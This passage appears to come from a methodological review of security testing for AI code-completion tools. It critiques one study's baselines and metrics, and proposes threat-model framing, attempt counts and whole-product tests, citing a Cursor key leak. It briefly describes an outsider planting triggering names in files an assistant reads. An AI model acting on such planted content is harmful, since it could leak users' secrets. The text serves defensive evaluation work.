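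Tessa and colleagues conclude that the security methods damage working code. Their main comparison can't show this, because it doesn't include the same models without the methods. SVEN's underlying models were weak at coding, so they might have passed few of the tests even without SVEN. The researchers also report a stricter measure that supposedly counts only programs that pass these tests and satisfy every scanner. SafeCoder scores 10.2% on it, but only 3.0% of its programs passed the tests, so the measure can't be right as described.

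### What fault testing can borrow

Adversarial evaluations usually state what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. Fault testers could likewise list which parts of the prompt may vary and who could plausibly vary them. For example, CCTEST's numbered variable names do not look much like the names programmers ordinarily use. A fault that appears only with such a name matters little for everyday quality, but it could matter a lot if an outsider can add the name to a file that the tool reads.

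The number of attempts should also be part of the result. If 1% of variants cause a fault and a tester picks them at random, the chance of finding at least one in *k* attempts is:

1 − 0.99ᵏ

This is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Finding no faults in ten variants is therefore much weaker evidence than finding none in 1,000. Testers could publish a running count of faults as requests increase, so that readers can compare methods at the same number of requests. Tessa and colleagues recommend reporting the number of queries and the number of empty responses, which can make a tool look safer than it is if they go unreported.

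A security test should cover the product that people use. The leaked key in Cursor came from the editor's record of viewed files, which a test of the model alone would never include. A tester could put a harmless fake key in a configuration file, exclude the file, open it briefly and then request suggestions elsewhere. JetBrains tests completion by running its real editor, and a security test could use the same setup with the filters and delays switched on.
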